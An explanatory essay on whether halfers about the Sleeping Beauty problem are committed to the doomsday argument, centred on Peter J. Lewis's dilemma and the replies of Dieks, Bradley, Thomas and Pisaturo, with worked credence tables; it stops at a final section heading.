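# Peter J. Lewis on Sleeping Beauty and the doomsday argument: are halfers committed to early doom?

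## The two problems and what Lewis's note claims

The doomsday argument uses probability to conclude that humanity will probably end sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. It reasons that our place in history would be surprisingly early if the species had a long and populous future, but fairly typical if it ended soon. The Sleeping Beauty problem asks what someone should believe when she wakes during an experiment and cannot tell which day it is. Philosophers call people who answer 1/2 halfers and those who answer 1/3 thirders. Both problems involve self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is, such as "today is Monday". This resemblance raises the question of whether a halfer must expect humanity to end early.

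The philosopher Dennis Dieks (2005) argued in *Reasoning About the Future* that thirders should find the doomsday argument ineffective, while halfers "should agree that doom is imminent". He added that the halfers are wrong. Peter J. Lewis (2009), in *A note on the Doomsday Argument*, argued that the doomsday argument fails for thirders and halfers alike, so neither group has to expect an early end because of it.

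David Lewis, who defended the halfer answer in 2001, is a different philosopher from Peter J. Lewis. The label "Lewisian halfer", common in this literature, refers to David Lewis.

### Sleeping Beauty

Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) brought the puzzle into the philosophical journals. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all of this in advance. The problem is to say what her credence in heads, meaning her degree of belief from 0 to 1, should be when she wakes. Elga points out that the drug need not be real, since all that matters is that Beauty believes the set-up is as the researchers describe it.

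On waking, Beauty knows that she is in one of three predicaments: the coin landed heads and it is Monday, it landed tails and it is Monday, or it landed tails and it is Tuesday. The two tails predicaments belong to the same course of events, in which she wakes on both days, and differ only in which day it is. The two camps divide their credence among the three predicaments as follows.

| Predicament on waking | Usual halfer | Thirder |
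|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The halfer reasons that Beauty went to sleep with a credence of 1/2 in heads and has learned nothing since, because she always knew she would wake at least once. The thirder imagines running the experiment a hundred times. The coin lands heads in about fifty runs, with one waking each, and tails in about fifty, with two wakings each, so about a third of all wakings follow heads.

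Elga's own argument for 1/3 does not rely on repetition. If Beauty learns that the coin landed tails, she has no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so her credences in the two tails predicaments must be equal. If she learns instead that it is Monday, she should give heads 1/2. This is because the researchers need the result of the toss only on Monday night, so they could wake her first and toss afterwards, and this choice should make no difference to her credence. She would then be considering a fair coin that nobody has yet tossed. Heads-Monday and tails-Monday are therefore equally credible too, so all three credences are equal and each is 1/3.

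A halfer has to reject some part of this argument. David Lewis held that Beauty, on learning that it is Monday, should raise her credence in heads to 2/3, the value the halfer column of the table gives once Tuesday is ruled out. Others, called double halfers, keep her credence at 1/2 even then, so they must question how Elga connects her credences before and after she learns the day.

Elga agrees with the halfer that Beauty gets no new information on waking, in the sense of evidence that rules out some way the world might be, and that her memory is intact when she first wakes on Monday. Elga argues that her credence in heads should change anyway, because her position in time has become relevant to the toss. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. Since she cannot tell which day it is, her overall credence must be an average of the two, and so fall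 below 1/2. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that she will wake on Monday with a credence of 1/3, having learned nothing and forgotten nothing, yet her credence on Sunday is 1/2. Elga accepts that this violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which a person who foresees such a future credence should adopt it now. A halfer who stays at 1/2 throughout avoids the conflict.

### The doomsday argument

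According to Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, the physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, works through the same simplified version that Bostrom uses. About 60 billion people have been born so far, so someone alive now has a birth rank (their place in the order of all human births) of roughly 60 billion. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion.

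Let the credence in each total be 1/2 before birth rank comes into it. If one is equally likely to occupy any place in the order, the probability of having a particular rank is 1/N, where N is the total number of humans who will ever live. That is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger, a thousand times less. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences on evidence, then gives the credence in the smaller total:

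(1/2 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (1/2 × 1/200 billion + 1/2 × 1/200 trillion) = 1000/1001, or about 0.999.

The exact rank does no work in this sum. Any rank up to 200 billion would give the same result, because every such rank is possible on both hypotheses and is a thousand times more probable on the smaller one. (A rank above 200 billion would refute the smaller total outright.)

The rise from 0.5 to 0.999 is the doomsday shift, the increase in one's credence that few humans will ever live after learning that one's birth rank is early. The final credence depends on the initial one. Bostrom starts with only 5% on the smaller total and arrives at about 98%, while someone who started at one in a thousand would end close to one half. For this reason, Leslie insisted that the argument does not show that doom will strike soon, only that it is more probable than we had thought, and he took the argument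 as a reason to work harder at preventing disasters. The two hypotheses also specify numbers of people, not dates, so inferring an early end from a small total requires a further step.

### Two assumptions about observers

Nobody drew us at random from a list of all humans, so the figure of 1/N needs a defence. Bostrom defends it with the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which says that you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class. The choice of reference class can decide the result. Olum imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten humans on heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You know that you are one of the humans. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you should be nearly certain of heads, since on tails you would probably have been a chimpanzee. If they do not, your credence in heads stays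 at 1/2. Olum finds it odd that the answer should depend on the intellectual capacities of chimpanzees when you already know that you are not one.

Under the rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the doomsday case, you weight each possible total by the number of people in it before considering your birth rank. The larger total has a thousand times as many people, so its credence rises from 1/2 to 1000/1001. The early birth rank then favours the smaller total by a factor of a thousand, and the two factors cancel, leaving 1/2 for each total. Under SIA, the risk of extinction therefore depends only on ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and other threats.

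A simpler case, which Olum takes from Leslie and Bostrom, shows how the two assumptions differ. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people on heads or a thousand on tails, in numbered rooms. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom start with a credence of 1/2 in heads and raise it to 0.99 on learning the room number. Olum starts with about 0.01, because a thousand possible people would be right to believe in tails and only ten would be right to believe in heads. On learning the room number, he raises it to 1/2.

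Olum then replaces God with an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers, and describes two ways to run the trial. In one, the experimenter picks all the occupants at random, so finding yourself in a room is strong evidence for tails. In the other, you have a guaranteed place whichever way the coin lands, so finding yourself in a room gives you no evidence about the coin. Olum expects everyone to agree about both trials and to disagree only about which one resembles coming into existence. Olum chooses the random one because every occupant can then reason in the same way. At most ten people could have a guaranteed place, since there are only ten rooms if the coin lands heads. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone could treat their own existence as guaranteed, but it will not persuade someone who thinks possible people should not be counted at all. Leslie and Bostrom both reject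 SIA, though Bostrom, a leading defender of SSA, thinks the doomsday argument ultimately fails.

### The note and its two horns

Lewis's note changed between its first and second appearances. Lewis first posted *A note on the Doomsday Argument* in July 2009. In that version's abstract, he claims only that the doomsday argument fails because it does not take into account the lesson of Sleeping Beauty. He does not say there what the lesson is, and halfers and thirders would draw different ones.

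The August 2009 version is much more definite. In it, Lewis presents advocates of the doomsday argument with a dilemma. If they are thirders about self-location, knowledge of birth rank has no effect on their credences about the survival of the species, so the argument fails. If they are halfers, knowledge of birth rank may confirm smaller total populations over larger ones, where confirming a hypothesis means raising one's credence in it. But a smaller total population does not necessarily mean a shorter future, and Lewis adds that the same evidence may even confirm longer survival over shorter.

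The journal *Analysis* published Lewis (2010), *A note on the doomsday argument*, in volume 70, pages 27 to 30. The note's catalogue entry still has the one-sentence abstract from July and does not mention halfers. The note cites Elga's paper, David Lewis's reply to it and the published version of Dieks's article, among other works.

On this account, a thirder has no doomsday shift to explain. A halfer may have to accept the shift and favour a smaller total number of humans, but Lewis objects to what the doomsayer infers from it. So Lewis and Dieks agree about thirders, and they also agree that the doomsday argument is a bad one. They disagree only about what a halfer must conclude. Lewis's abstract denies that halfers must expect an early end, but not that they must accept the doomsday shift.

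Lewis sided with neither camp. In a separate article, *Credence and self-location*, Lewis (2010) argued that Beauty's credence that the coin landed heads should be 1/2, while her credence that it landed heads and today is Monday should be 1/3. This looks inconsistent, since Beauty knows on waking that the first is true exactly when the second is, and the two have the same value in both columns of the table above. Lewis replies that the first proposition is uncentred, meaning that it concerns only what the world is like, while the second is centred, meaning that it also concerns where one is in the world. Lewis thinks the earlier debate went wrong by treating uncentred propositions as a special case of centred ones. The halfer horn of the dilemma is therefore not a defence of Lewis's own answer to the puzzle.

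Lewis still did not accept the doomsday argument in later work. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, Lewis (2013) compared it with the argument that we are more likely than we thought to be living in a computer simulation, and concluded that differences between the two allow the simulation argument to succeed while the doomsday argument fails.

The 2009 dilemma and Dieks's claim about halfers both assume that a person's answer to Sleeping Beauty settles how that person should treat birth rank. But Beauty is one woman who wakes once or twice, while the doomsday argument concerns billions of different people, some of whom may never exist.

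## Carrying a Sleeping Beauty answer over to the doomsday argument

Dieks compares our position in history with Beauty's when she learns that this is her first waking, and the other parts of the two problems correspond accordingly.

| Sleeping Beauty | Doomsday argument |
|---|---|
| Heads: one waking | Small total: 200 billion people |
| Tails: two wakings | Large total: 200 trillion people |
| A waking | A human life |
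| "I am awake" | "I exist" |
| "It is Monday" | "My birth rank is early" |
| "It is Tuesday" | "My birth rank is above 200 billion" |

Beauty wakes on Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails, just as the first 200 billion people live whether the total population is 200 billion or 200 trillion. The match is closest in a version of the doomsday problem from *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, in which a fair coin is tossed once a civilisation's population reaches 200 billion. If it lands heads, the civilisation is destroyed immediately, and if it lands tails, the population grows to 200 trillion. Anyone born before the toss is in a position like Beauty's on Monday in Elga's variant, where the researchers have not yet tossed their coin.

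Real humanity has no such coin, and its total could be any of a vast range of numbers. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, spreads credence evenly over every total from 1 to 10<sup>100</sup> and then takes birth rank into account. A total of exactly 100 billion becomes a thousand times more credible than a total of exactly 100 trillion. But there are far more large totals than small ones, and the thousand totals just above 100 trillion are together about as credible as a total of exactly 100 billion. So the credence of 0.999 in the smaller total depends a good deal on the simplifying assumption that only two totals are possible.

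### Updating on "it is Monday"

Suppose the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, and she updates by conditionalization, setting her new credence in heads to her old credence in heads given that it is Monday. David Lewis's halfer had credence 1/2 in Monday with heads and 1/4 in Monday with tails, so her credence in heads becomes 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. The thirder had credence 1/3 in each, so her credence in heads becomes 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2.

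The halfer and the thirder disagree only about the odds of heads Beauty should start with. Both update in the same way when she learns that it is Monday. She was certain to find this if the coin landed heads and had an even chance if it landed tails, so the news doubles the odds of heads. The halfer goes from even odds to 2 to 1 in favour, and the thirder goes from 2 to 1 against to even odds.

In the doomsday argument, an early birth rank multiplies the odds of the smaller total by a thousand instead of two. Someone who reasons like the halfer starts at 1/2 and reaches 1000/1001. Someone who reasons like the thirder first weights each total by its population, which gives the smaller one a credence of

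(1/2 × 200 billion) ÷ (1/2 × 200 billion + 1/2 × 200 trillion) = 1/1001.

Learning the rank then brings this up to 1/2.

| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Heads, thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Small total, reasoning like the halfer | 1/2 | 1000/1001 |
| Small total, reasoning like the thirder | 1/1001 | 1/2 |

An early rank therefore supports the smaller total for everyone in the table, including the thirder. In *Monty Hall, Doomsday and confirmation*, Bradley and Fitelson (2003) distinguish what the evidence supports from what one should finally believe. In their example, the universe will contain one, two or three people, and you learn that you are the second. If the three totals began equally credible and every rank within a total was equally likely, your credence is now 3/5 in a total of two and 2/5 in a total of three. These values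 depend on the starting credences, but the claim that your rank supports two over three requires only that a given rank be less probable the more people there are. Bradley and Fitelson note that Elliott Sober disputes even that assumption.

A thirder weights the totals by population, so totals of one, two and three start with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Learning that you are second raises the probability of two from 1/3 to 1/2 and leaves that of three at 1/2. You end up thinking the two totals equally likely, even though your rank is evidence for the smaller one.

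### The sense in which birth rank has no effect

On the thirder horn of Peter Lewis's dilemma, "knowledge of birth rank has no effect" on credences about human survival. This is true only relative to the ordinary estimate of 1/2 from which the calculation began, because learning her rank raises a thirder's credence in the smaller total from 1/1001 back to 1/2.

In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) distinguish the two baselines. One is the probability that a human history contains N people, whether or not you are among them. The other is the probability that you find yourself in a history of N people, which they take to be proportional to the first probability multiplied by N. Once you learn your rank, you divide by N again, which gives back the first probability with any totals too small to include you removed.

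They illustrate this with houses. Take one road with ten houses and another with a thousand. If you pick a house at random from all 1,010, it will probably be on the long road. If you then learn that it is the third from the north end, the two roads become equally likely, because each has one such house. The odds are the same as if you had tossed a coin to choose the road. Kopf and colleagues claim only that nobody who starts from the more basic probability needs the doomsday argument. They do not claim to have refuted it, since a doomsayer can insist on starting from the other baseline. *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999), by Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock, describes the same cancellation as two opposing pieces of evidence, with our existing at all favouring later doom and our existing now favouring sooner doom.

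Birth rank may also have no effect in a more literal sense. Thomas (2021) points out in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* that we already know we live before whatever future disaster separates a short history from a long one. That knowledge rules out every late rank. Someone who now looked up the number of past births would learn little more about the future, whether she was a halfer or a thirder. No actual person has been in the state in which a thirder has a credence of 1/1001 in the smaller total.

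### Dieks on forecasts and dates

This last point is close to Dieks's central argument. In *The Probability of Doom*, Dieks (2001) called the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective". Bayes's theorem relates your credence before you take your date of birth into account to your credence afterwards, but it doesn't determine either one. The doomsayer treats the ordinary estimate of extinction risk as the earlier credence, but the theorem is equally consistent with treating it as the later one.

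In *Reasoning About the Future* (*Synthese*, 2007), Dieks gives a reason for treating our ordinary forecast as the "after" figure. We use scientific probabilities to make predictions because we know that we live now, a certain time before the events in question. For example, an estimate of the chance that an asteroid will strike in the next hundred years is meant for people who know which hundred years those are. Our ordinary forecasts therefore already take our place in history into account, and updating on it again would count it twice.

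Suppose we forgot the date. For all we knew, we might be living long after the possible catastrophe, in which case humanity survived it, so our credence in a long history should rise sharply. Elga's averaging argument lowers Beauty's credence in heads in the same way while she does not know the day. If we then relearned the date, our credence should return to the original forecast. A thirder accepts these shifts in credence for Beauty and so, according to Dieks, should find the doomsday argument ineffective.

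Dieks stresses that none of this relies on SIA, the principle that your existence is evidence for more observers. According to a sceptical comment on the 2001 version in the Anthropic Preprint Archive, Bostrom's online collection of such papers, Dieks's starting credences would have to agree with SIA, which makes Dieks "a closet supporter" of it. The comment is right about the arithmetic. If the credence in the smaller total is 1/2 once you know your rank, and all ranks within a total are equally likely, then by Bayes's theorem it must have been 1/1001 beforehand. But Dieks reaches that number by working backwards from the assumptions behind forecasts, and someone could accept it for asteroids without accepting SIA as a general rule.

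A halfer, by contrast, says that Beauty's ignorance of the day leaves her credence in heads at 1/2. If ignorance of the date likewise leaves credence in the smaller total at 1/2, then learning the date raises it to 1000/1001, and Dieks concludes that halfers should expect imminent doom. Peter Lewis contests the step from a smaller total to an earlier end. Dieks thinks halfers are wrong because their reasoning gives someone who doesn't know the date a forecast that is correct only for someone who does.

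The weak point is the row of the first table that pairs "I am awake" with "I exist". Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake whatever happened, which is the halfer's main reason for saying that waking teaches her nothing. But nobody knew before being born that they would be born. A halfer could therefore apply SIA to people and not to wakings. Beauty is one person on heads and one person on tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2, and it rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Credence in the smaller human total still starts at 1/1001 and ends at 1/2. This halfer agrees with David Lewis about Beauty but has no doomsday shift, so Dieks's inference needs a further premise, that one's own existence is no more informative than Beauty's waking. Leslie would supply that premise. In a reply that Kopf and colleagues quote, he objects to treating ourselves as though we had once been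 immaterial souls hoping for bodies, with a better chance of getting one the more bodies there were to be.

### Accepting both conclusions

The inference is no threat to halfers who also accept the doomsday argument. Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, defends both the halfer answer and the doomsday argument, and derives them from the idea that what evidence supports depends on how you came by it. For example, if every fish in a catch is longer than six inches, this seems to show something about the lake, until you learn that the net could not hold anything smaller.

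Bradley distinguishes two ways of drawing a sample. A random procedure gives every member of the population the same chance of selection. A procedure biased towards some property picks out a thing with that property whenever there is one. Suppose an urn contains one small ball if a coin landed heads, and one small and one large ball if it landed tails. You draw one ball, and it is small. If the draw was random, the probability of getting a small ball was 1 on heads and 1/2 on tails, so the result supports heads. If the ball fell through a hole too narrow for large balls, it was bound to be small either way, so you have learned nothing about the coin.

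Bradley treats the doomsday argument like the random draw. Suppose the universe contains either one person or two, each alone in a numbered cubicle, and you learn that you are person 1. Person 1 exists on both hypotheses, but if there are two people, you might have been person 2. Learning that you are person 1 therefore supports the hypothesis that there is only one person. If your credence in that hypothesis was 1/2, and you were equally likely to be either of the two people if there were two, it rises to 2/3. Bradley does not need the two positions to be equally likely, since any chance that you were person 2 gives some support to the smaller population.

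Beauty's waking is like the narrow hole. She was certain to wake on at least one day however the coin landed, and she could not have observed a day she slept through. "I am awake" therefore has a probability of 1 given either heads or tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

Bradley considers different kinds of evidence in the two cases, since the counterpart of "I am person 1" is "it is Monday". But the method extends easily to Monday. The Monday waking happens on both heads and tails, and on tails Beauty might have been in the Tuesday waking instead, so learning that it is Monday raises her credence in heads to 2/3. This is David Lewis's answer, and the arithmetic is the same as in the cubicles. For a halfer of this kind the two problems match, provided that the people in the cubicles were going to exist on either hypothesis. Bradley grants that talk of a selection procedure is only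 a metaphor when applied to one's own location, which leaves room for Olum's objection. If someone had filled the cubicles at random from a large pool, being in one at all would have lowered your credence in a single occupant to 1/3, and learning that you were person 1 would have brought it back to 1/2.

Accepting both conclusions also has counterintuitive consequences that Bradley does not take into account. Olum describes a gambler about to throw fair dice who will spend any winnings on space colonies, which would greatly increase the number of future people. By doomsday reasoning, she should think she is less likely to win than the dice alone would suggest. Schwarz imagines a device that will destroy humanity if a certain unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and secure our survival for millions of years if it is odd. Our early birth rank would make us nearly certain that the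 digit is even. The Lewisian halfer already accepts a small version of this, because on Monday Beauty has a credence of 2/3 that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads. Someone who accepts that may also be able to accept the conclusion about the gambler, though a thousandfold shift is much harder to accept than a twofold one.

### The many-observers objection

Bradley replies to the other side that SIA, which cancels the doomsday shift, has worse results elsewhere. The best-known example is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories of the universe, one implying vastly more observers than the other, and are preparing an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because our existence already makes the theory with more observers overwhelmingly probable.

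Bradley finds a real case of this in quantum mechanics. On the Everettian interpretation, a measurement divides the universe into branches, with each possible outcome occurring in one of them. On the rival interpretation, only one outcome occurs, by chance. The branching universe contains many more observers, so SIA favours it enormously before anyone considers the physical evidence. In the doomsday argument, an early birth rank cancels the advantage of the larger population, but nothing cancels it here. If an outcome has a 70% chance on the rival interpretation, an Everettian assigns the same 70% to being in the branch where it occurs, so seeing the outcome favours neither interpretation. In earlier work, Bradley had defended a related complaint of Bostrom's, that people who do not know their birth rank can apply SIA.

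Bradley offers this in response to Dieks and Peter Lewis. It is a serious objection to SIA as a general principle, and it applies to the halfer who avoids the doomsday shift by counting people. It is weaker against Dieks, who denies relying on SIA, and it doesn't settle whether a thirder can avoid the shift by some narrower principle.

### Thirding from known chances

Thomas develops such a principle from David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which your credence in an outcome should normally equal its chance, if you know the chance. Thomas adds a condition about self-location, so that the known chance fixes your credence when your evidence picks out exactly one person and one time in every possible world it leaves open.

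Beauty meets this condition when she learns that it is Monday, so her credence in heads should then be 1/2. If she updates by conditionalization, heads-Monday and tails-Monday must have been equally credible before. Suppose the researchers had instead told her that either the coin landed heads and it is Monday, or it landed tails and it is Tuesday. This too leaves her one position for each result of the toss, so her credence in heads should again be 1/2, and heads-Monday and tails-Tuesday must also have been equally credible before. Each of the three predicaments therefore gets a credence of 1/3. Elga had to assume that Beauty should be indifferent between Monday and Tuesday if the coin landed tails, whereas Thomas derives this from the chances.

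Thomas treats the doomsday case the same way. In his version, there is a known chance of 1/2 that humanity will total 100 billion people (early doom) and 1/2 that it will total 100 quadrillion, a million times as many (late doom). You learn that you are the 70 billionth. This locates you completely, so your credence in early doom should be 1/2. Before learning your rank, then, you should have favoured late doom by about a million to one. Thomas admits that this looks "ridiculously" confident, but replies that having almost no idea who or when you are is a ridiculous position, so we should not be surprised if the right credences there are strange.

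A halfer who accepts conditionalization has to explain why Beauty's credence should match the known chance on Sunday but not on Monday, if she knows what day it is both times. David Lewis answered that on Monday she has inadmissible evidence, meaning evidence that entitles her to depart from the chance, as seeing how the coin landed would. Thomas doubts that anyone can justify this claim independently. Double halfers avoid the problem only by giving up ordinary conditionalization when Beauty learns the day.

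Thomas's principle applies only where there are known chances, so it does not by itself determine which of two fundamental theories physicists should believe. But a weaker form of the many-observers problem returns. Suppose the 100 quadrillion people of the larger total were a million widely separated copies of the same 100 billion. Even with very detailed evidence about yourself and your surroundings, you could then be any of a million people, and you should remain extremely confident in late doom. Thomas accepts this result but calls it the least satisfying part of the theory. The problem does not affect ordinary coin tosses, as long as the expected number of your duplicates does not depend on how the coin lands.

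## Checking whether fewer people means an earlier end

A halfer who accepts the doomsday shift ends up nearly certain of the smaller total, but that total can still leave many people to come. Widstam (2020), in *Everettian Illusion of Probability and its Implications for Doomsday and Sleeping Beauty*, compares totals of a trillion and a quadrillion people for someone with a birth rank of 100 billion. The credence in the smaller total rises from 1/2 to 1000/1001, and Widstam adds, "Doom is expected sooner." Even with the smaller total, 900 billion people are still to come, nine times as many as have lived so far.

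In the halfer horn of his dilemma, Lewis objects to this last step. His boldest claim is that the evidence for fewer people in total may also favour longer survival. This would require the expected total to fall while the expected future grows.

### Total longevity and future longevity

Lewis cites Pisaturo (2009), who had already drawn the distinction in *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* and argued that the key error in the doomsday argument is "to conflate future longevity and total longevity".

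Pisaturo (2011), in *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong*, explains the charge with Leslie's numbers. Leslie starts from the risk that humanity will end within about 150 years, or roughly 20 billion more births. About 60 billion people have already lived, so Leslie uses this risk as the credence that the total will be 80 billion. But this credence is supposed to belong to someone who has not yet taken their birth rank into account and so cannot add 20 billion to 60 billion. For all they know, 20 billion more births could bring the total to 25 billion or to 25 trillion.

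Pisaturo criticises what the doomsayer puts into Bayes's theorem, much as Dieks does in arguing that ordinary forecasts already reflect the date. On the halfer horn of his argument, Lewis objects instead to reading the result as a forecast of an early end. He would still object if the halfer began with a reasonable credence in each total number of people, formed without considering birth rank.

The same distinction appears earlier in the work of a halfer who defends the doomsday argument. Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, says that the shift appears only if we ask how long humanity will survive in total. It does not appear if we ask how long humanity will survive after us. Take his case of one or two people again, with a credence of 1/2 in each. Before you know which person you are, your credence that somebody comes after you is 1/4,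 because you would have to be the first of two. Learning that you are person 1 raises it to 1/3, even though a population of one has also become more credible. (Bradley prints 3/4 and 1 where the figures should be 1/4 and 1/3, but he has the direction right.)

Bradley offers this as a "softener", to make the doomsday argument easier to accept. A doomsayer can therefore agree with Lewis that the total and the future are different and still think we can learn something important about the total from the argument.

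### Two small cases

The cases below illustrate Lewis's claim but are not quoted from the note. First, suppose Beauty is a Lewisian halfer. When she wakes, she will wake again only if the coin landed tails and it is Monday, and she gives this a credence of 1/4. On learning that it is Monday, she raises her credence in heads to 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for tails. Tails now guarantees another waking, so her credence that she will wake again rises from 1/4 to 1/3. She has become more confident both that the coin landed heads, the outcome with fewer wakings, and that she will wake again. This is because the news ruled out Tuesday, which has no wakings after it.

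Now suppose there will be either two people or four, and your credence in each is 1/2. Given either number, you are equally likely to be any of the people. The expected number of people is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by your credence in each.

| What you have learned | Credence in a total of two | Expected total | Expected number still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about your rank | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
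| "I am first" | 2/3 | 8/3 | 5/3 |
| "I am second" | 2/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 |
| "I am third" | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| "I am fourth" | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Someone who learns that they are first expects fewer people in total than before (8/3 instead of 3) but more people after them (5/3 instead of 1). So Lewis's stronger claim is true in this case, but the result depends on the rank. Someone who learns that they are second changes their credences in the two totals in exactly the same way, but expects fewer people after them than before (2/3 instead of 1).

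### The same sums with billions and trillions

In these cases the larger total is only twice the smaller. In the usual doomsday argument it is a thousand times the smaller, and learning your rank lowers the expected number of people still to come. If the total is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, again with a credence of 1/2 in each, a halfer who doesn't know their rank expects about 50 trillion people to come after them. After learning that their rank is 60 billion, they expect about 340 billion. For someone who learns that they are near the very beginning of a large population, the expected number rises only if the larger total is less than about 5.8 times the smaller.

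We can also measure a future by the probability that at least a given number of people are still to come. Before learning their rank, this halfer has a credence of only about 3/4 that at least 100 billion people are still to come, because they might be near the end of the smaller population. Afterwards they are certain of it, since even the smaller total leaves 140 billion. But their credence that at least a trillion people are still to come falls from about 1/2 to 1/1001. Learning an early rank therefore reassures the halfer that the end is not immediate but makes a very long and populous future look extremely unlikely, and most people who worry about doom would want to know both.

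The result is different again if more than two totals are possible. Schwarz, who spreads credence evenly over every total up to 10<sup>100</sup>, points out that after updating on our rank we should think it much more likely that we are in the first half of all humans than in the second. With a rank of 50 billion, our credence that we are in the first half rises from 1/2 to over 99%. This is hardly a forecast of imminent doom, although the expected number of humans still to come does fall, from about a quarter of 10<sup>100</sup> to about a two-hundredth of it.

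### Which baseline does the argument need?

All of these comparisons start with someone who does not know their rank. Doomsayers usually present the argument this way. In the version in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, for example, you first learn only that you belong to the population and then learn that your rank is early.

But nobody reading the argument is in that position. Suppose that in the case of two or four people you had known all along that you were first, and had given each total a credence of 1/2. You would expect an average of two more people. If a halfer persuades you to raise your credence in the smaller total to 2/3, you will expect 5/3. By this measure the halfer has moved you towards doom, even though someone who didn't know their rank would expect only 1. Similarly, Beauty's credence of 1/3 in another waking is higher than 1/4, but lower than the 1/2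 that anyone who simply knew it was Monday and trusted the coin would have.

This objection is an analysis of the arithmetic, not a published reply to Lewis, but Bostrom's account of the doomsayer's aim supports it. In *The Doomsday Argument*, he says the doomsayer has no new information to give you. You already know your birth rank and have some opinion about how long humanity will last. The doomsayer claims that you have misjudged your evidence and should change your credences on the same evidence.

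Bostrom compares you to a Mr. Simpson, who chooses by coin toss between an urn of ten numbered balls and an urn of a million. Simpson draws ball number 7 and says the odds are still fifty-fifty. We can correct him by asking what he would have thought before he saw the number. We consider his earlier ignorance only to work out what he should think now, so the relevant comparison is between his present "fifty-fifty" and the correct 99.999% for the ten-ball urn. If the doomsday argument works in the same way, the baseline is the credence people actually have when they already know their rank, and 5/3 should be compared with 2.

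The two horns of Lewis's dilemma do not seem to share a baseline. The table below gives the expected number of people still to come when the total is either two or four. The thirder begins by weighting each possible total by its size, which gives a probability of 1/3 to two people and 2/3 to four.

| | Rank unknown | After learning "I am first" | Rank known all along, totals equally credible |
|---|---|---|---|
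| Lewisian halfer | 1 | 5/3 | 2 |
| Thirder | 7/6 | 2 | 2 |

Lewis says that knowledge of birth rank has no effect for the thirder. That is right if we compare the middle column with the last one, since the thirder ends at 2, but the same comparison shows the halfer becoming more pessimistic. Lewis also says that, for the halfer, the evidence may favour a longer future. That is right if we compare the first two columns, but on that comparison learning the rank does affect the thirder, who goes from 7/6 to 2. The doomsday argument fails for the thirder either way. For the halfer, much depends on which comparison we choose.

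Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* applies the difference between evidence and final belief to the doomsday argument. On a weak reading, our birth rank is only evidence against a large total, while on a strong reading we should end up more confident of extinction. A thirder who cancels the shift with SIA has an objection only to the strong reading. The halfer horn seems to be a reply to the weak reading, because it concerns what the evidence confirms.

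### What a defender of Lewis can say

A defender could point out that evidence confirms a hypothesis by raising your credence in it, so the rise must be measured from a credence that doesn't already take your birth rank into account. Lewis's claim about confirmation is therefore correct, but it leaves open whether the halfer ends up more pessimistic than other people, which is what most readers of the doomsday argument want to know.

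A better reply uses Pisaturo's point against the objection. The objection uses the figure of 1/2 both for someone who doesn't know their rank and for someone who does, but the same credence need not be right for both. If 1/2 is the ordinary forecast, and ordinary forecasts already take the date into account, then the halfer has nothing left to update on and can go on expecting two more people. If 1/2 is the credence of someone who doesn't know their rank, nobody has shown that the informed forecast should ever have been 1/2.

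Pisaturo gives a reason to doubt that a real risk estimate could serve both purposes. If a species' only serious danger is an asteroid strike, with the same risk every year, then the present is equally likely to be any year in the gap between two strikes, given the gap's length. But if the species has just built a defence that makes strikes very rare from now on, and the gap is long, the present is probably near its beginning. Leslie likewise expects the risk to drop after the next century and a half, once humanity spreads through the galaxy. An estimate like that already contains information about where we are in history. A commenter called Manfred objected that Pisaturo's calculation moves the date of the defence along with the present, when it should vary only our position. Pisaturo answered that Leslie's estimates do take the present as their fixed point. That seems a fair description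 of Leslie's estimates, but it doesn't show that nobody could form an estimate that isn't tied to the present.

The reply is much less convincing when the chances are known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin after the first person has lived, and the result decides whether the population stops at two or goes on to four. The coin gives everybody the same chance of 1/2 for each outcome. But if the first person is a Lewisian halfer, they expect 5/3 more people, whereas the chances alone would give 2. Schwarz's device, which is set to destroy humanity if an unknown digit is even, is harder still for Lewis, because in that case a smaller total is the same thing as an earlier end.

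### From people to years

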